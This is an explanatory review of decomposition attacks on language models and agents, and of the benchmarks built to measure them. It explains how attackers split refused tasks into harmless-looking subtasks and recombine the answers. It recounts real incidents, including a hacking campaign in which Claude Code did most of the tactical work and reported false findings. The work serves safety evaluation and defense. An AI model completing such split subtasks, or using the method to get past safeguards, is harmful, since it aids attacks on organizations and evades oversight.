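# Measuring vulnerability to decomposition attacks: benchmarks and evaluation designs

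## What decomposition attacks are and what a test of them has to measure

A decomposition attack gets an AI model to help with a harmful task that it would refuse if asked directly. The attacker splits the task into smaller requests that each look harmless, has the model do them one at a time, and combines the results. Companies that release large language models train them to decline requests for things like working malware, and many add filters that screen prompts and answers. Most of these safeguards check one request or answer at a time, so they can miss a well-made decomposition attack, in which no single request looks harmful.

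Since 2024, several research groups have built tests of how well decomposition attacks work. The results depend heavily on each test's design.

### The attack in three steps

Suppose a newspaper sets up a chatbot to help readers with crossword clues and instructs it never to give out a completed crossword. A reader pastes in the whole puzzle and asks for the solution, and the chatbot declines. The reader then enters a single clue, "Capital of Norway, four letters", and the chatbot answers OSLO. After asking about thirty more clues one at a time, the reader has the completed crossword. Solving a crossword harms nobody, so it is a convenient stand-in for harmful tasks.

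A monolithic request puts the whole task in one prompt, like the full crossword, and a subtask is one piece of it, like a single clue. The decomposer splits the task into subtasks. The target model answers them, and the test measures its vulnerability. The composer combines the answers into a final result. The reader fills both the decomposer and composer roles in the crossword, but in most tests a program or a second AI model does.

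An attacker usually has to work out which smaller questions would help answer the harmful one. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack as an algorithm. The attacker fixes the number of rounds and the number of questions per round. In each round, the attacker's own model uses the harmful question and its notes so far to write a batch of subquestions, each of which makes sense on its own. Every subquestion passes through the provider's input filter, if there is one, then through the target model, then through any output filter. The attacker's model extracts the relevant part of each reply that gets through and adds it to the notes. After the last round, it answers the harmful question from those notes. Working in rounds lets later questions build on earlier answers.

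*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) described the idea shortly before it became known as a decomposition attack. It used the term "mosaic prompts" for cases in which a user queries a model several times in independent contexts and combines the permitted answers into a forbidden whole. The paper noted that the user has to know how the pieces fit together, or learn it from the model along the way. The automated version, in which a model does the splitting and combining, dates from 2024, when *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* first circulated.

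Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) describe a similar scheme in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They started from a different concern, that developers check their models for misuse one at a time. They argue that many harmful tasks combine a hard but innocent part with an easy but malicious one. An attacker can give the hard part to a capable model with good safeguards and the easy part to a weaker model with poor ones. In their experiments, such pairs succeeded far more often than either model alone. This means only the subtasks sent to the well-safeguarded target model need to look harmless.

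Both 2024 papers dealt with models that produce text, code or images. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) extended the testing to agents, models that use software tools and carry out actions. An agent's subtasks change files, databases and messages. These changes combine in the environment as the agent completes each subtask, so the composer may have little left to do.

### Why grading one prompt and one answer misses the attack

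An ordinary safety test sends a model a list of harmful requests, one per prompt, and a grader decides whether each reply is acceptable. The newspaper's chatbot would get a perfect mark because it refused the one request for a full solution. A more thorough grader might also check the answers to the thirty clues, and would find each one acceptable. Both graders would be right about the individual replies, even though the thirty answers together gave the reader the full solution.

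Glukhov and colleagues define the ordinary test formally. For every request *q* there is a set *T*(*q*) of forbidden outputs. An answer *a* scores 1 if it belongs to *T*(*q*) and 0 otherwise, and the model counts as secure only if the score is 0 for every request and every answer. The word OSLO belongs to no forbidden set, so a chatbot can satisfy this definition while revealing the solution to every puzzle the newspaper prints. Glukhov and colleagues propose instead to measure how much closer the whole exchange has brought the attacker to the forbidden answer, which they express as an amount of leaked information.

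In their 2023 paper on mosaic prompts, Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no screening of outputs can guarantee security against decomposition attacks without severely restricting what the model is good for. A model that refused every subtask that could contribute to an attack would be useless, yet it would get the best score on a test that rewarded every refused subtask.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the gap can be between asking a model a question directly and asking it in pieces. The test used fifty multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and answered 1.3% correctly. When a small model without safeguards split the questions, sent GPT-5 the pieces and then answered from the replies, 45.3% of the final answers were correct. Not all of the increase is due to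 GPT-5, because the small model was free to guess, and a blind guess scores better than a refusal on a multiple-choice question. But someone who saw only the 1.3% would have concluded that GPT-5 gave an attacker almost no help.

### How it differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak tries to make the model answer the forbidden request itself. If a chatbot is not supposed to give readers a finished crossword, a reader could jailbreak it by convincing it that he is the crossword editor. Asking for the answer to one clue after another would be a decomposition attack instead.

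A successful jailbreak produces a reply that the model should not have given. A grader can find that reply, and the developer can train the model not to give it again. A successful decomposition attack may leave no such reply anywhere in the records. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could enable harm without ever producing a malicious output. A jailbreak test can therefore stop at the target model's reply, but a decomposition test also has to measure what the attacker can do with the combined replies.

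Attacks that spread over several turns of one conversation fall between single-prompt jailbreaks and decomposition attacks. Some of them work up gradually to the forbidden answer, and Brown and colleagues class the one they tested as a multi-turn jailbreak. The subtasks of Kothamasu and colleagues don't need a shared conversation, because the agent can do each one without any memory of the others. This distinction affects which evidence is relevant. According to CFO Dive, Cisco researchers evaluated 15 leading models and found success rates for single-prompt attacks to be an unreliable proxy, since hackers increasingly use multi-stage prompts. That finding is a good reason to distrust one-prompt tests, but it tells us less about decomposition, because a multi-stage attack can still end in a request for the forbidden thing.

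### Two cases outside the laboratory

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. They had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that split each operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. The framework also tracked progress and gathered the results across sessions. The campaign applied the three-step scheme at scale, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

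Several details affect how to test for such attacks. Claude itself did part of the splitting, a job that Brown and colleagues, for instance, give to a much weaker model. It also reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so counting completed subtasks would have overstated what the attackers got. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and tests of single prompts contain no such activity.

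The campaign shows that capable attackers split their tasks in real attacks, but it doesn't show how much they could have done by splitting alone, because they also used a cover story. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be running defensive tests, and Anthropic's full report calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. The shorter version on Anthropic's website counts both the cover story and the splitting as "jailbreaking".

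Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the campaign's operating model has since spread to every class of actor the company investigated. That model is largely autonomous attacks, and splitting is only one part of it, so this is not a count of decomposition attacks.

In an August 2026 study, Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, examined prompt logs from many attackers. The logs came from machines on which criminals had run coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had exposed them online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos lists "task decomposition", which means splitting risky actions across several sessions and files, among the methods that worked.

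The press gave this finding more prominence than Talos did. Infosecurity Magazine made it the headline of its article, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. The article's clearest example is a toolkit called Hephaestus, whose operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents so that none of them had the full objective. Talos describes splitting as one of several simple methods. Another, which was among the most common, was to claim ownership of the equipment under attack.

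Logs like these can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they come only from hackers careless enough to leave them where others could find them, and nobody ran the same tasks again without splitting them. Two episodes in the logs still matter for test design. In one, an attacker gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task, so the safeguards had withheld something that was available elsewhere. In the other, an attacker was building a tool to flood servers with traffic. The model began to push back only after it had delivered a basic working version, so counting refusals would make the exchange look safer than it was.

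### What an evaluator has to decide

A test uses stand-ins for the attackers and defenders in these cases but keeps the target model, which papers also call the victim, frontier or strong model. A weak model, less capable and without effective safeguards, represents the attacker's own resources. It often serves as decomposer and composer, and its unaided score shows what the attacker could have done without the target. In the crossword example, a reader who can fill in 18 of the 30 clues alone can credit the chatbot with at most 12. Jones and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an attacker who can already produce the harmful result can trivially "misuse" any model by having it copy the result out.

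A helpful-only model is one that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators use it to check that a task is possible, since failing an impossible task is not evidence that the target model is safe. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. It can serve as a defense for the target model, or the evaluator can use it beforehand to check that the subtasks look harmless. A session is one conversation, and a new session starts without the earlier messages. A chatbot given thirty crossword clues in one session can notice that it is filling in a grid, but if each clue comes in a separate session, it can't notice this unless something outside the chatbot keeps a record.

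Whoever builds a test of decomposition attacks has to settle these questions, and the answers move the reported numbers:

- Which harmful tasks to use. A crossword that the reader can solve alone shows nothing about the chatbot.
- How to split the tasks, and how to check that the pieces look harmless.
- How capable the simulated attacker is, and how many questions it may ask.
- Whether the subtasks arrive in one session, in many, or from several accounts.
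- What counts as a refusal, as opposed to an attempt that failed.
- How to score the combined result. A grid with 28 correct words out of 30 could count as a failure or as 93%.
- What the attacker could have done without the target model.
- How to score a monitor that looks at a series of requests together, including how often it accuses people who merely like crosswords.

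## Choosing harmful tasks that are hard, refused and answerable

Testing decomposition attacks requires a list of harmful tasks, and safety researchers' existing lists were poorly suited to this. Brown and colleagues, whose biosecurity questions GPT-5 refused in the example above, set three conditions for a suitable task. A weak model must fail it, a safeguarded model must refuse it, and a strong helpful-only model must be able to do it. They named their procedure for producing such tasks Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) because it also tests stateful defenses, which track a user's earlier requests.

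### What each condition guards against

Misuse uplift is what the target model adds to a weak model's score. If the weak model can already complete 90 out of 100 harmful tasks, the uplift will be small for every target, however careful it is, and the evaluator will learn almost nothing about how the targets differ.

The refusal condition requires that the target model refuse a task when it is posed as a single request. If the model complies, an attacker has no reason to split the task. A high score on tasks the model doesn't refuse shows that it can complete them, but not that decomposition got past a safeguard.

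The third condition excludes tasks that no model can complete. If 40 of 100 tasks are impossible and an attack completes 30, the misuse rate (the share of tasks completed) is 30%, even though the attack completed half of the 60 possible tasks.

Few tasks meet all three conditions. A task must be too hard for a weak model but within a strong model's ability, and developers must also have trained their models to refuse it. Brown and colleagues tried starting from difficult mathematics questions and from the standard requests that researchers use to test jailbreaks, but found no question in either source that was both hard and refused. Presumably the mathematics questions were harmless and the jailbreak requests were too easy.

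### Why WMDP and HarmBench do not fit

The best-known set of questions on hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) presented it as 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Researchers still use a somewhat smaller version. *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668 questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. WMDP's main purpose is to test "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact.

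Li and colleagues wanted to publish the WMDP questions, but a public list of dangerous questions would have helped attackers. They therefore wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is close to it or is a component of it. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. This made WMDP safe to release but left very few questions that a model would refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both have strong safety training, answered more than 99.9% of the questions when Brown and colleagues tested them.

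Li and colleagues had run into the same problem when testing whether a jailbreak could recover knowledge they had removed from the model Yi-34B. They took one biology question and one cybersecurity question from WMDP, and had to alter both slightly before the original Yi-34B would refuse them.

Brown and colleagues found that splitting WMDP's biology questions gave lower accuracy than asking a strong model directly. But the target was willing to answer those questions anyway, so an attacker would not need to split them. An evaluator who used WMDP to measure decomposition attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that decomposition hurts the attacker.

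They raise the same objection to the two 2024 papers that introduced automated decomposition. Glukhov and colleagues measured leaked information on WMDP questions. Jones and colleagues used, among other tasks, Python scripts generated by Claude 3 Opus. Brown and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the published examples. The objection is stronger against some uses of these datasets than others. WMDP can't show that splitting a task got the attacker something a direct question would not, but it can still show how much information passes through a series of subtasks, which is what Glukhov and colleagues set out to measure.

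WMDP's biology questions were also fairly easy when the benchmark came out. In the 2024 paper, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answered 65.5% of them correctly and Yi-34B answered 76.3%, while guessing would give 25%. The cybersecurity questions were harder, and the two models scored 42.9% and 45.8%. Li and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't make a model unsafe, because the model may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into the steps for building a weapon. In a decomposition attack the composer does the combining, so the warning applies to the attacker's whole system, not just the target.

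The tasks in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks, are too easy. According to Brown and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B completes more than 90% of them with minimal prompting. The model is small enough to run on an attacker's own machine and has no real refusal mechanism for harmful requests. An attacker who has it gains little by getting help from a better model on these tasks, whether by splitting them or by any other method.

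### How BSD produces its questions

The BSD procedure starts from WMDP and makes the questions worse. GPT-4.1 rewrites each question into a more dangerous one on the same topic. In one cybersecurity example, a question about what a known type of phone malware can do became a question about developing malware that avoids detection. Three filters then remove whatever fails one of the conditions. For the biology questions, Brown and colleagues give these numbers:

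| Stage | What a question needs to pass | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by GPT-4.1 | (no filter) | 4,800 |
| Answerable | Several strong helpful-only models all choose the same option | 4,042 |
| Refused | Claude 3.5 Sonnet declines to answer | 1,227 |
| Hard | Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B answer wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 30% of the rewritten questions that reached it, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the WMDP originals, so the rewriting made the questions sound more dangerous. But it seldom made them hard. The last filter kept only questions that the two weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, and it removed 96% of what was left. A model guessing at random would get that many runs wrong on 63% of questions, so hundreds would have survived if the weak models had been guessing. They must have known most of the answers.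 Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore refuses many biology questions that small open models can already answer.

The appendix of the paper counts the candidates differently. It describes three rounds of generation:

- The first round produced 3,000 candidates from WMDP biology questions, of which 15 survived the filters.
- Brown and colleagues then identified ten plausibly harmful topics that the set did not yet cover and asked GPT-4.1 for 2,000 candidates on those. This time 26 survived.
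- A final round of 2,500 candidates added 16 more.

Removing the seven most similar questions brought the total from 57 to 50. The three rounds add up to 7,500 candidates, but the main text reports 4,800, which no combination of the rounds gives. Both accounts end with the same 50 questions, so the discrepancy does not change the attack results. The survival rate is uncertain, at 1.0% if there were 4,800 candidates and 0.7% if there were 7,500.

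The rounds also show how much the final set depends on what the researchers asked for. Candidates on the ten new topics survived more than twice as often as those in the first round. A misuse rate of 45% on BSD therefore describes only fifty questions, drawn from the narrow range that passes all three filters and on topics that Brown and colleagues thought to include. It doesn't mean that an attacker could complete 45% of dangerous biology tasks.

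The same procedure gave 15 cybersecurity questions. Brown and colleagues state in their abstract that frontier models consistently refuse both datasets, but they report in the appendix that every model they tested refused the cybersecurity questions much less often than the biology questions. They give this as part of the reason decomposition attacks add less in cybersecurity than in biology. The cybersecurity set meets the refusal condition only loosely, so a small uplift on it is weak evidence that decomposition attacks work badly in cybersecurity.

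### Checking that the questions are really hard

A small model may fail a question because the question is badly written. To check that BSD's questions are difficult biology, Brown and colleagues tested ten models that rarely refuse, since refusals would lower a model's score regardless of its ability. They ran these models on biology questions from WMDP, from the general-knowledge exam MMLU and from LAB-Bench, which consists of biology research tasks. They then reduced each model's scores to one number, the first principal component, which captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can. They interpreted this number as a measure of general ability in biology.

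They then tested whether BSD ranks the ten models in the same order as this measure. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.94 for BSD and 0.11 for WMDP biology. A value of 0.94 is about what one would get if the two orderings differed only by each model swapping places with a neighbor. A second analysis, which mapped the datasets by how similarly the models scored on them, placed BSD close to the LAB-Bench research tasks and far from WMDP.

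The filters explain some of that 0.94, because they kept questions on which strong models agree and small ones fail. Any set chosen that way will tend to rank strong models above small ones. The position near LAB-Bench is better evidence, because LAB-Bench had no part in the selection. WMDP's low figure may partly reflect questions so easy that the better models all score about the same, in which case a handful of questions would determine their order.

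### An answer key made by models

A question passes the first filter in the BSD procedure when all the strong models choose the same option, and that option counts as the correct answer. No biologist checks the answers at any step. In WMDP, by comparison, at least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

Models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, and the difficulty filter makes shared mistakes more common in the final set. Suppose the strong models had agreed on a wrong answer to 1% of the 1,227 questions that reached the filter, or about 12 questions. A weak model that gave the right answer to one of these would be marked wrong, so the question would tend to pass as hard. If all 12 passed, they would make up about a quarter of the final fifty. The 1% is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real rate, but the example shows that an answer key can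 be much less accurate for the final questions than for the candidates.

A wrong answer key would inflate the measured success of an attack. When asked about the subtasks, the target model would probably make the same mistake as the other strong models. The weak model would base its final answer on that mistake, and the evaluator would record successful misuse even though the attacker had received false information.

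High scores can't rule this out. When Qwen2.5-72B split the questions and used Gemini 2.5 as its target, 88% of the final answers matched the key. This shows that another pair of models agrees with the consensus, which we would expect whether or not the consensus is correct. The most direct check would be to have specialists review the questions, which would be inexpensive because there are only fifty.

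The agreement filter also removes questions to which the strong models give different answers. Some of these are surely ambiguous, but others may be the hardest questions in the pool, which only one model answered correctly. BSD therefore contains questions that were difficult for small models but fairly routine for the strong models that produced the answer key.

Some models also have more than one role. In an experiment on the number of subtasks, GPT-4.1 is the target but also wrote the questions, and Mixtral-8x22B is the attacker's weak model but also helped to select the questions by getting them wrong. This overlap makes the absolute scores harder to interpret, but the comparison between few and many subtasks should still be valid because the overlap affects both equally.

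### Refusals from a single model

The refusal filter used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so other targets may not refuse the same questions. GPT-5 refused nearly all of them, but o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered 77.7% correctly when asked directly. Brown and colleagues' attack on o3-mini reached 81.2%, only 3.5 points more.

Ranking models by misuse rate is therefore misleading. The same attack reached 68.8% on OpenAI's o3 and 46.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o3-mini appears the most vulnerable to decomposition attacks mostly because it seldom refuses these questions. Every jailbreak in the comparison also scored between 84% and 87% on o3-mini, because there were few refusals to bypass.

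The filter also distorts comparisons of refusal rates. Brown and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses over 90% of BSD questions, but they chose those questions because the model refused them. They report the same figure for o3, which would be more informative, though their results table shows o3 answering 31.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. A model that refuses over 90% of questions must score below 10% unless the evaluator gives credit for some refusals.

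One remedy is to test each target only on questions that it refuses, but each target would then face a different set, so a gap between two targets might come from the questions. Another is to use the same questions for every target and report the direct score next to the attack score, so that readers can see how much refusal the attack had to evade. The second takes less work and makes targets easier to compare, but for a target like o3-mini it leaves very few questions on which splitting could matter.

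GPT-4.1 was told to make the questions more unsafe when it rewrote them, so a safeguarded model may be reacting more to alarming words than to the knowledge needed to answer them. In that case, some of the attack's success comes from the milder wording of the subtasks, and splitting the question adds less than it appears to.

### Selecting questions the weak model got wrong

The difficulty filter can make tasks look harder than they are, because some pass it by luck. Suppose a reader has an even chance of solving any crossword clue on any given day. An editor gives him each clue on five separate days and keeps only those he missed at least four times. About 19% of the clues pass by luck alone. They look very hard for him because he solved them in at most one of five attempts, but on a sixth day he would solve about half of them.

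BSD keeps questions by the same rule, so the weak models could score at most 20% in the filtering runs. Using those runs as the baseline for misuse uplift would set the baseline too low and overstate the uplift from the target model. In later runs, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the subtasks, answered them and combined the answers without help from a stronger model, and it got between 27.6% and 33.2% right. The set-up differs from the filtering runs because the model worked through subtasks first, but one would expect a rise of this kind if some questions were kept because the weak models had been unlucky on them.

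Fresh runs remove only part of the bias. Some of a weak model's errors are consistent, such as a misconception about a particular virus, and the filter selects questions that trigger such errors in Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B. Another model of the same general ability would have other misconceptions and would probably do better on these fifty questions. An evaluator could measure the remaining bias by taking the baseline from a comparable weak model that wasn't used in the filtering. The larger open models that Brown and colleagues also tested aren't suitable for this comparison because they are more capable.

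### Fifty questions, and how they age

With fifty questions, each counts for two percentage points. A misuse rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, if the questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best decomposition attack scored 46.0% and the best single-prompt jailbreak 46.7%, a gap of about a third of one question. Brown and colleagues repeated their attacks up to five times, which reduces the effect of chance differences between runs but adds no new questions. Comparisons between two attacks on the same questions are more reliable than the 14-point margin implies, because both attacks are tested on the same easy and hard items. The 15 cybersecurity questions count for almost seven points each, with a margin of about 25 points, so only very large differences on them are informative.

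Tasks also don't stay difficult for long, because open models keep improving. Brown and colleagues asked some larger open models to answer the biology questions without help from a target. Qwen2.5-72B got 68% right and Qwen3-235B got 73%. Qwen3-235B also scored 73% when it sent subtasks to GPT-5, so GPT-5's help didn't raise the score. BSD therefore no longer meets its own difficulty condition for an attacker who can run Qwen3-235B. A benchmark can also stop meeting the refusal condition when a developer retrains its models and changes what they refuse.

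One response is to run the procedure again with different models. Brown and colleagues did this to make an easier set for studying a small target model, Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced Qwen2.5-7B in the filter with a version about a fourteenth of its size and got 126 biology questions. BSD's difficulty therefore depends on the pair of weak and strong models used to build it. Making a harder set would require helpful-only models much stronger than those attackers can download. Brown and colleagues note that developers and their red teams often have such models, unreleased, while attackers do not.

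Scores on a new question set also can't be compared directly with older results. If a target scores 45% on the 2025 questions and its successor scores 30% on harder ones, the drop could come from better safeguards or from the change of questions. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to run the older target on the new set, which is possible only while its developer still offers it.

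### Restricted access

Questions that are safe to publish tend to be ones that models will answer, and Li and colleagues and Brown and colleagues handled this conflict in opposite ways. Li and colleagues removed the dangerous material and released the rest as WMDP. They kept 122 sensitive biosecurity questions private and found that two models, tested before and after unlearning, scored about the same on them as on the public biology questions. They concluded that the public set is a reasonable stand-in for more hazardous knowledge. This result supports using WMDP to test what a model knows, but not what it refuses.

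Brown and colleagues kept the dangerous questions but restricted access to them. Their code for the attacks and defenses is public in the *bsd misuse* repository, which links to the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Researchers who want the questions must describe their project, background, institution and plans for storing the data, and promise not to pass it on. The paper prints two of the cybersecurity questions as examples.

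Restricting access to the questions also helps measurement, because it makes them less likely to end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well from memory. But readers without access can't check whether the answer key is right, how alarming the wording is or whether some questions are nearly duplicates, and problems of these kinds are the most likely to distort BSD's results.

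## Splitting tasks into harmless-looking subtasks and checking that they are harmless

A test for decomposition attacks needs hard tasks that models refuse, and a split of each task into pieces that all look harmless. Suppose a reader asks the newspaper's chatbot for all the across answers in the crossword and then for all the down answers. The chatbot should decline both requests. If it complies, it has failed an ordinary refusal test twice, and an evaluator who records a successful decomposition attack has misidentified the weakness. If it declines, the evaluator may credit it with resisting decomposition when it only refused two openly forbidden requests.

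Brown and colleagues have a model write new subtasks during the attack, as do Glukhov and colleagues. Three agent benchmarks instead use subtasks prepared in advance. DecomposedHarm (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) consists of fixed scripts that people checked. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MT-AgentRisk, for which a model rewrote harmful tasks from older benchmarks. (The lead author, Xu Li, is not the Li of the WMDP paper.) Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks in DecompBench to be split into subtasks.

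| | DecomposedHarm (agent part) | MT-AgentRisk | DecompBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks | 582 | 365 | 253 |
| Where they come from | AgentHarm | Four older benchmarks | 101 new seed tasks |
| Subtasks or turns per task | 3 to 13, median 7 | 2 to 7, mean 3.2 | 3 to 9, mean 6 |
| Check that they are harmless | People reviewed the splits | None in the main text | Three guard models, plus one person on a sample |

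### Fixed scripts that people checked

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reuses and describes the agent part of DecomposedHarm. This part contains 582 harmful sequences that come from AgentHarm, a collection of openly malicious requests to agents, and 583 sequences that are ordinary multi-step jobs with the same structure.

Each harmful sequence has a mark at the subtask where the harmful goal becomes achievable. In 479 sequences this is the last subtask, and in the other 103, one to six more subtasks follow. The mark lets an evaluator distinguish a target that stopped in time from one that refused only after the attacker had everything he needed.

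The later work by Pramod and colleagues also provides a check on the scripts. They had a model, Gemma 4, play both the agent and its tools, turning each sequence into a full record of what an agent might do. A second model, Claude Opus 5, then searched each record, without seeing the original mark, for the first message in which the agent commits to a concretely harmful action. In many records, that message came several subtasks before the mark. In 105 of 1,164 records (two versions of each harmful sequence), Claude Opus 5 found no concretely harmful action.

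If an agent does something harmful halfway through a sequence, the subtask that prompted it was probably not harmless, even though the agent had not yet achieved the final goal. The 105 records without any harmful action are harder to interpret because they could be either ideal decompositions, in which only the combination of subtasks does harm, or sequences that do little harm.

Two problems limit how much this re-rating can show. Pramod and colleagues showed Gemma the overall goal, and it sometimes acted on the goal before the script reached that point, so some of the early harm comes from their procedure. The rating is also unstable. When two models rated the same 40 records, they picked the same message in 27. An earlier round of labels and the final one agreed on 212 of 548 sequences.

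Pramod and colleagues showed Gemma the goal because many subtasks are ambiguous on their own, and an agent would often misinterpret them. This ambiguity is a drawback of making subtasks look harmless. A reader who shortens his clue to "a capital, four letters" makes it look more harmless, but the chatbot may then answer ROME or LIMA. If the target never receives the other subtasks, the test may record failures caused by vague wording rather than by safeguards.

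### Older tasks, rewritten over several turns

Xu Li and colleagues started with 365 tasks that each fit in a single prompt. Many came from *OpenAgentSafety*, a benchmark in which agents work with real tools such as browsers, file systems and messaging platforms. Another 15 were harmless office tasks that the researchers turned into harmful ones by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote all 365 as sequences of turns, choosing for each task from a list of rewriting methods.

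Only 30.4% of the rewrites, about 111 tasks, divide the task into subtasks. The rest leave the harmful task whole and reach it indirectly, which makes them closer to multi-turn jailbreaks. Across six models, the rewriting raised the attack success rate (here, the share of tasks completed) by an average of 16 percentage points, but that average mostly reflects tasks that were not divided. Whether a task was divided seems to matter little, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 69.4% of the decompositions and 73.2% of the others, a gap within the margin of error.

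Claude wrote every split, so the results could depend on that choice of model. Xu Li and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder rewrite 100 of the tasks. Its versions also raised attack success for every agent, though slightly less than Claude's did.

Four professional attackers also rewrote 25 tasks each, without seeing the list of methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 39% of those tasks when asked directly and 93% of the experts' versions, a rise of 54 points. With model-written versions, its success rose by 27 points on the full benchmark and by 44 points on a subset of 100 tasks. The experts worked on different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that automatic rewriting understates what a skilled person could do. The gap between 27 and 44 points, for the same agent and rewriting method, also shows that results from 100 tasks can differ substantially from results on the full benchmark.

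Attack success also depends on how finely the splitter divides a task. When Xu Li and colleagues had a model spread 70 of the tasks over five to ten turns, attack success rose with the number of turns. Kothamasu and colleagues found no consistent trend in DecompBench, but they compared different tasks with different numbers of subtasks, and they point out that this can't isolate the effect of the number. Xu Li and colleagues' design is better because it divides the same task more and less finely.

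*Unsafer in Many Turns* defines a decomposition as one whose subtasks each appear benign. Its main text reports no test of this, so a reader can't tell how many of the 111 decompositions meet the definition.

### Tasks built to come apart

Kothamasu and colleagues doubt that tasks from older benchmarks split well. The pieces may still reveal the harmful purpose, or the split may need steps that no real attacker would take. They therefore worked in the opposite order, drawing the steps first and writing the task afterwards. They set four criteria:

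- Inherent maliciousness: the whole task is harmful.
- Inherent decomposability: the task takes a sequence of steps that depend on one another, and no single action completes it.
- Benign subtask isolation: no subtask is a harmful instruction on its own, but completing all of them achieves the harmful goal.
- Execution difficulty: the whole task is too hard for a weak model without safeguards.

The last criterion resembles Brown and colleagues' requirement that a weak model fail the task. To test it, Kothamasu and colleagues gave all 253 tasks to a small Llama model that a developer had altered after training to stop it from refusing requests. The model did not complete any of the tasks, though it did not refuse any either.

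Construction began with a catalogue of 335 "capabilities", each a basic action in the simulated workplace where the agents operate, such as querying a database or posting a message. Software collected these from the documentation and interfaces of the workplace's services. Each capability is labelled with its inputs and outputs, and tagged with one or more of ten roles it can play in an attack.

The researchers then wrote 101 seed tasks by hand, in eight categories such as data theft and financial crime. A seed consists of a goal, a target and a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of boxes and arrows without loops. Each box is a step, and an arrow from one box to another means that the second step needs the output of the first. In a graph for the prize crossword, "solve 1 across" and "solve 7 down" would each have an arrow to "read the shaded squares". A seed's boxes name only the kind of step,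 not the action that carries it out.

A program turned the seeds into concrete graphs by giving each box a capability with a matching tag. It included some optional steps at random and added a conversion step wherever one step's output didn't fit the next step's input. One seed could therefore produce many graphs. A rule removed duplicates, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected graphs that resembled no plausible attack. GPT-4o then wrote up each graph as a request that states the desired result without the steps, and added the names of files, tables and people. After the authors checked the tasks by hand, the benchmark had 253 tasks, which use an average of 2.6 of the workplace's services.

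Some seeds produced many more tasks than others. Audit tampering and financial crime account for 22 of the 101 seeds but about 118 of the 253 tasks, while data theft accounts for 29 seeds and at most 33 tasks. Tasks from the same seed share a goal and an outline, so the 253 tasks provide less evidence than 253 independent tasks would. The overall score also depends heavily on how agents handle a few kinds of office fraud.

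### Why a model still does the final split

The graph's capabilities can't be relied on as harmless subtasks. Kothamasu and colleagues chose capabilities that they consider neutral, but these are neutral only as long as they lack details. "Insert rows into a table" is routine office work, but once the finished task specifies which table and which values, the same step can be an openly harmful instruction that a safety filter would reject.

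GPT-4o therefore splits each finished task again. It receives the harmful task and a description of the workplace, which an attacker would also have, but not the graph. It wrote 1,522 subtasks for the 253 tasks. Its instructions include rewriting methods adapted from MT-AgentRisk, so the subtasks look harmless partly because of their wording and not only because of how GPT-4o split the task.

The hand-drawn graph ensures that a task has several dependent steps, but not that the subtasks are harmless. Whether they are harmless depends on the decomposer, GPT-4o, and a different decomposer would produce different subtasks from the same 253 tasks.

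### What the guard models' approval is worth

Kothamasu and colleagues checked the 1,522 subtasks by giving each one separately to three guard models, without the task it came from. Llama Guard 4 labeled 97.3% of them benign, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%. These figures are averages over three randomness settings, which changed the results by less than a point. One person also labeled 150 randomly chosen subtasks and agreed with Llama Guard 4 on 94.7% of them, Qwen3Guard on 98.7% and Granite Guardian on 97.3%.

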